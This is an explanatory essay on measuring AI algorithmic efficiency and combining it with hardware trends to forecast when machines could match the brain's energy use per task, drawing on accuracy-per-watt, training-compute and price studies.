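Better software can also make an AI system more efficient by reducing the computation it needs to reach a fixed level of performance on the same chip. This is called an improvement in algorithmic efficiency. Krauss and Olin-Ammentorp extended only the hardware trend in their forecasts of parity, though several estimates suggest that algorithms improve faster than chips.

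In *Intelligence per Watt*, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI tested language models that can run on a personal computer or workstation (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025). They found that accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, and they attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips.

### Accuracy per watt

The metric is the share of questions a model answers correctly, divided by the average power the chip draws while answering. The researchers collected 500,000 real prompts to ChatGPT, 500,000 reasoning problems, and 38,500 multiple-choice questions from two difficult tests. Chat prompts have no single right answer, so another language model judged whether each reply was at least as good as one from a much larger model.

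For each year, they paired a leading local model with a leading local chip. The last column shows the average power, calculated by dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model | Chip | Correct answers | Accuracy per watt | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 watts |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 watts |
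| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 watts |

The factor of 3.1 for models is 71.3 divided by 23.2. It measures how many more questions the newer model got right, not how much less energy it needed for the same ability. Little room remains for this kind of gain, because a perfect score would be only 1.4 times the 2025 result.

The factor of 1.7 for chips comes from average power falling from 293 watts to 171. But power depends on the model as well as the chip. The study's results for Qwen3 models on the same M4 Max imply about 353 watts, which would make the newest chip look worse than the oldest. The chips are also more than two years apart, since Nvidia's data sheet for the Quadro card dates from 2019.

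Accuracy per watt doesn't account for how long an answer takes. Running the same small model, an iPhone in the study drew 9.5 watts and the M4 Max drew 240. The reported accuracy per watt was about 7 times as high on the phone, though the listed accuracy and power imply more than 20 times. But the phone took 37 seconds per question and the M4 Max took 3.5, so the phone's accuracy per joule was only twice as high.

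Accuracy per joule is the better measure for comparisons with the brain. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that it rose 18-fold, with models contributing a factor of 3.1 and chips a factor of 5.9. Newer chips helped both by finishing sooner and by drawing less power. Over two years, the total gain is a factor of 4.2 a year. But the paper is inconsistent about the period, and one caption gives it as 16 months, which would make the rate 8.7 a year.

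Dividing 1 by accuracy per joule gives the energy used per correct answer, including the energy used on wrong ones. For GPT-OSS-120B on the M4 Max, this is about 24,000 joules, enough to run a brain for 20 minutes. When the model answers 64 questions at once on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip, the figure is about 760 joules, enough to run one for 38 seconds. Many people could answer an everyday chat prompt in less than 20 minutes, but few could answer the graduate-level questions at all.

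These figures include only the chip's energy, and the software sensors that measured it can be off by 10% to 15%. The main results are for single questions rather than long conversations or agents' tasks.

### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, researchers usually study training. They collect the scores, release dates and training computation of many models, then estimate how much less computation a newer model needs to reach the same score as an older one.

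*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and other researchers, gave an influential early estimate that the computation needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from its number of parameters and the amount of text it was trained on. They let each parameter and each word count for more in later years, and chose the rate of increase that best fitted the data. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

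Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a broader measure of ability. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is capability, F is the training computation in FLOP, k is the benefit of extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within a family, because these share the same algorithms and data. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every model and see how fast it rose. The yearly reduction in computation at constant capability is

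e^(Δb/k) = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, and the estimate of k comes from just 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama. The first two families imply annual reductions of about 5-fold and 4-fold, and the third implies 20-fold. Including statistical error, the range is from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports much faster progress. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the post tracks over time the least training computation any model had used to reach that score, and fits a line to the results. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement falls about 60-fold.

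Individual lines range from a twofold fall to a 30,000-fold fall. One critic took this range as a sign that the method is unreliable, and also suspected that the results depended on two unusually large models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew that claim. The author's best guess was 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

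*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also forecast that by 29 September 2026 someone would match the score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp with about a twentieth of its training computation, with an 80% range from a two-hundredth to a half. The critic's later version of this forecast, which relied partly on the author's data and judgement, was about a thirteenth. Scoring the forecast requires the index to keep the same tests, but the author expected them to change.

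### Why the rates disagree

Much of the difference comes from measuring different things. MIRI's estimate is for catching up with an ability that some model already has, which a developer can do by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the effect of each model's own training. MIRI's approach suits a forecast of how fast an ability will spread, but it doesn't count the energy used to train and run the larger model.

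MIRI's estimate also includes gains from post-training, which the threefold estimate leaves out. Post-training can teach a model to reason at length before answering, which reduces training computation partly by using more computation when the model runs. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training computation, but it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens per answer. A forecast of energy per task based on MIRI's rate would have got the direction of change wrong for these two models.

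The measured rate of progress also depends on the target score. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match an image-recognition network from 2012 halved every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that a harder target would have given a faster rate, because early methods might need almost unlimited computation to reach it.

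Gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimates that new algorithms made training tens of thousands of times more efficient for developers who kept making their runs larger. Developers of small models gained much less, at a rate closer to that of hardware progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a much larger advantage over its predecessor in large training runs than in small ones.

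*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with an extreme model:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. Doubling A leaves capability unchanged, but doubling T to 20 quadruples it to 400. The usual method would attribute a factor of two of that gain to better algorithms, although the algorithms were the same. On this model, measured algorithmic progress would stop if training runs stopped growing. But developers may have favoured algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected computation to increase. If they had not expected this, they might have found other improvements.

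According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better training text may account for much of the measured gain, and relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates almost tenfold. The threefold rate is probably the safest of these estimates for a long forecast because it covers 11 years, but it may not apply to running a model.

### Prices as a check

Prices are a more direct check because they reflect the cost of running models. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token. They compared models with similar scores from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

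To isolate the gains from better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open models, which probably carry low profit margins because any company can host them. They divided the fall in these models' prices by the improvement in hardware and estimated that algorithms improved by a factor of about 3 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 90% confidence interval for this rate as 1.5 to 6.8. Gundlach and colleagues note that their estimate resembles the factor of 3.1 for models in the Stanford study, but this is a coincidence, because the Stanford factor covers two years and measures a rise in accuracy.

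Some of the fall in price also comes from shifting work into training. A developer can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger one but costs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that making a model 10 times more efficient to run takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. The extra training saves energy overall only if enough people use the model.

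Zhu's findings in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) are less encouraging. Zhu estimates from about 21,000 posted prices that the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the cheapest ones at each score. Zhu's data don't establish whether the price per completed task fell or rose.

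That last result is weak evidence of a stall. Zhu used counts of tokens per task from July or August 2026 and applied them to earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the lowest cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

A task's price is only a rough guide to the energy it uses, since the price also covers chips, staff and profit. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a task sold for one cent can use at most 0.1 kilowatt-hours before the electricity alone costs more than the price. A brain runs for five hours on that much energy, so the limit is usually too loose to show whether a person or a machine is more efficient. A steady fall in prices is better evidence that energy per task is falling, especially for open models.

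### Closing a thousandfold gap

Gains from hardware and software multiply. If each year chips become 1.4 times as efficient and algorithms need a third as many operations as the year before, energy per task falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year. The table shows how long it would take a machine that uses 1,000 times as much energy as a brain on a fixed task to match the brain's efficiency.

| Source of improvement | Yearly factor | Years to parity |
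|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1.4 | 21 |
| Accuracy per watt in the Stanford study | 2.3 | 8 |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Including gains from better algorithms therefore moves the crossing date by about 16 years, more than any disagreement over the recent rate of chip progress does. The middle row is the least meaningful because accuracy cannot keep rising at that rate and the study's measure leaves out time.

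The estimates based on training computation are more useful for forecasting the energy of learning. Grok 4's final training run used about as much energy as 14,000 human upbringings. If efficiency grows 1.4 times a year from better chips alone, training an equally capable model would take one upbringing's worth of energy after 28 years. At 4.2 times a year, it would take less than 7 years to reach that point, and with MIRI's central guess of 20 times a year for algorithms, about 3. The 3-year figure relies on new models catching up with existing ones, so it leaves out the energy used by the larger models they learn from.

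### Reasons to doubt the combined rate

A forecaster who counts the same gain in both the hardware and software trends will overestimate the combined rate of progress. This could happen with numbers that use fewer bits, which have contributed much of the recent progress in chips but also require models that still work at low precision. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5 and accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Even if the whole hardware gain were already part of the threefold software gain, closing a 1,000-fold gap would take 6.3 years instead of 4.8.

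The two trends could also slow down together. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic advances would not have happened without cheaper computation, because researchers find them through trial and error. If so, forecasters can still multiply the two trends while both continue, but if chips stop improving, algorithmic progress might also slow.

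Developers may also tune models to benchmarks, or train them on text that contains the answers. Zhu tested nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and found signs consistent with such contamination in six. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under two of three statistical methods it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price by 0.40 to 0.51 log units, about as much as Zhu's entire main estimate. If half of the logarithmic gain from algorithms were illusory for these reasons, the rate would fall from threefold to 1.7-fold, and closing a gap of 1,000 would take about 8 years.

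People also tend to use better models as they appear, and these often need more energy. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the most capable models on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as the price of achieving any given score fell. If a company always uses the newest system, its energy use per task could therefore rise indefinitely.

The right way to forecast parity with the brain is to measure gains at a fixed level of ability, since human ability hardly changes from year to year. But those gains can be counted only from when a machine first does the task. If a machine first does a task in 2028, using a thousand times as much energy as a person, the combined rate gives parity in about 2033. Progress on the hardest tasks can be slow. In the Stanford study, local models' success on the hardest group of reasoning problems rose only from 3.3% to 4.7%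 between 2023 and 2025.

Nobody knows how far algorithms can improve. For some problems, mathematicians have proved a minimum number of steps. For example, sorting a thousand items by comparing them two at a time takes at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. No one has found such a minimum for translating a page or writing software. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) tries to derive a general lower limit on the energy needed for intelligent behaviour, but it relies on an abstract definition of intelligence rather than measurements of such tasks.

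Progress could slow even though no floor is known. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) reports that improvements to classical algorithms, such as those for sorting and searching, became less frequent after the 1970s. Some of these algorithms may already have reached their theoretical best, and researchers may have found the easiest improvements first. Progress in AI algorithms could slow for the same reasons, and this would be hard to predict from present data. Hernandez and Brown suggested that most people would agree progress had slowed if efficiency doubled only every five years. At that rate, with chips improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, AI would close a 1,000-fold gap with brains in about 15 years.
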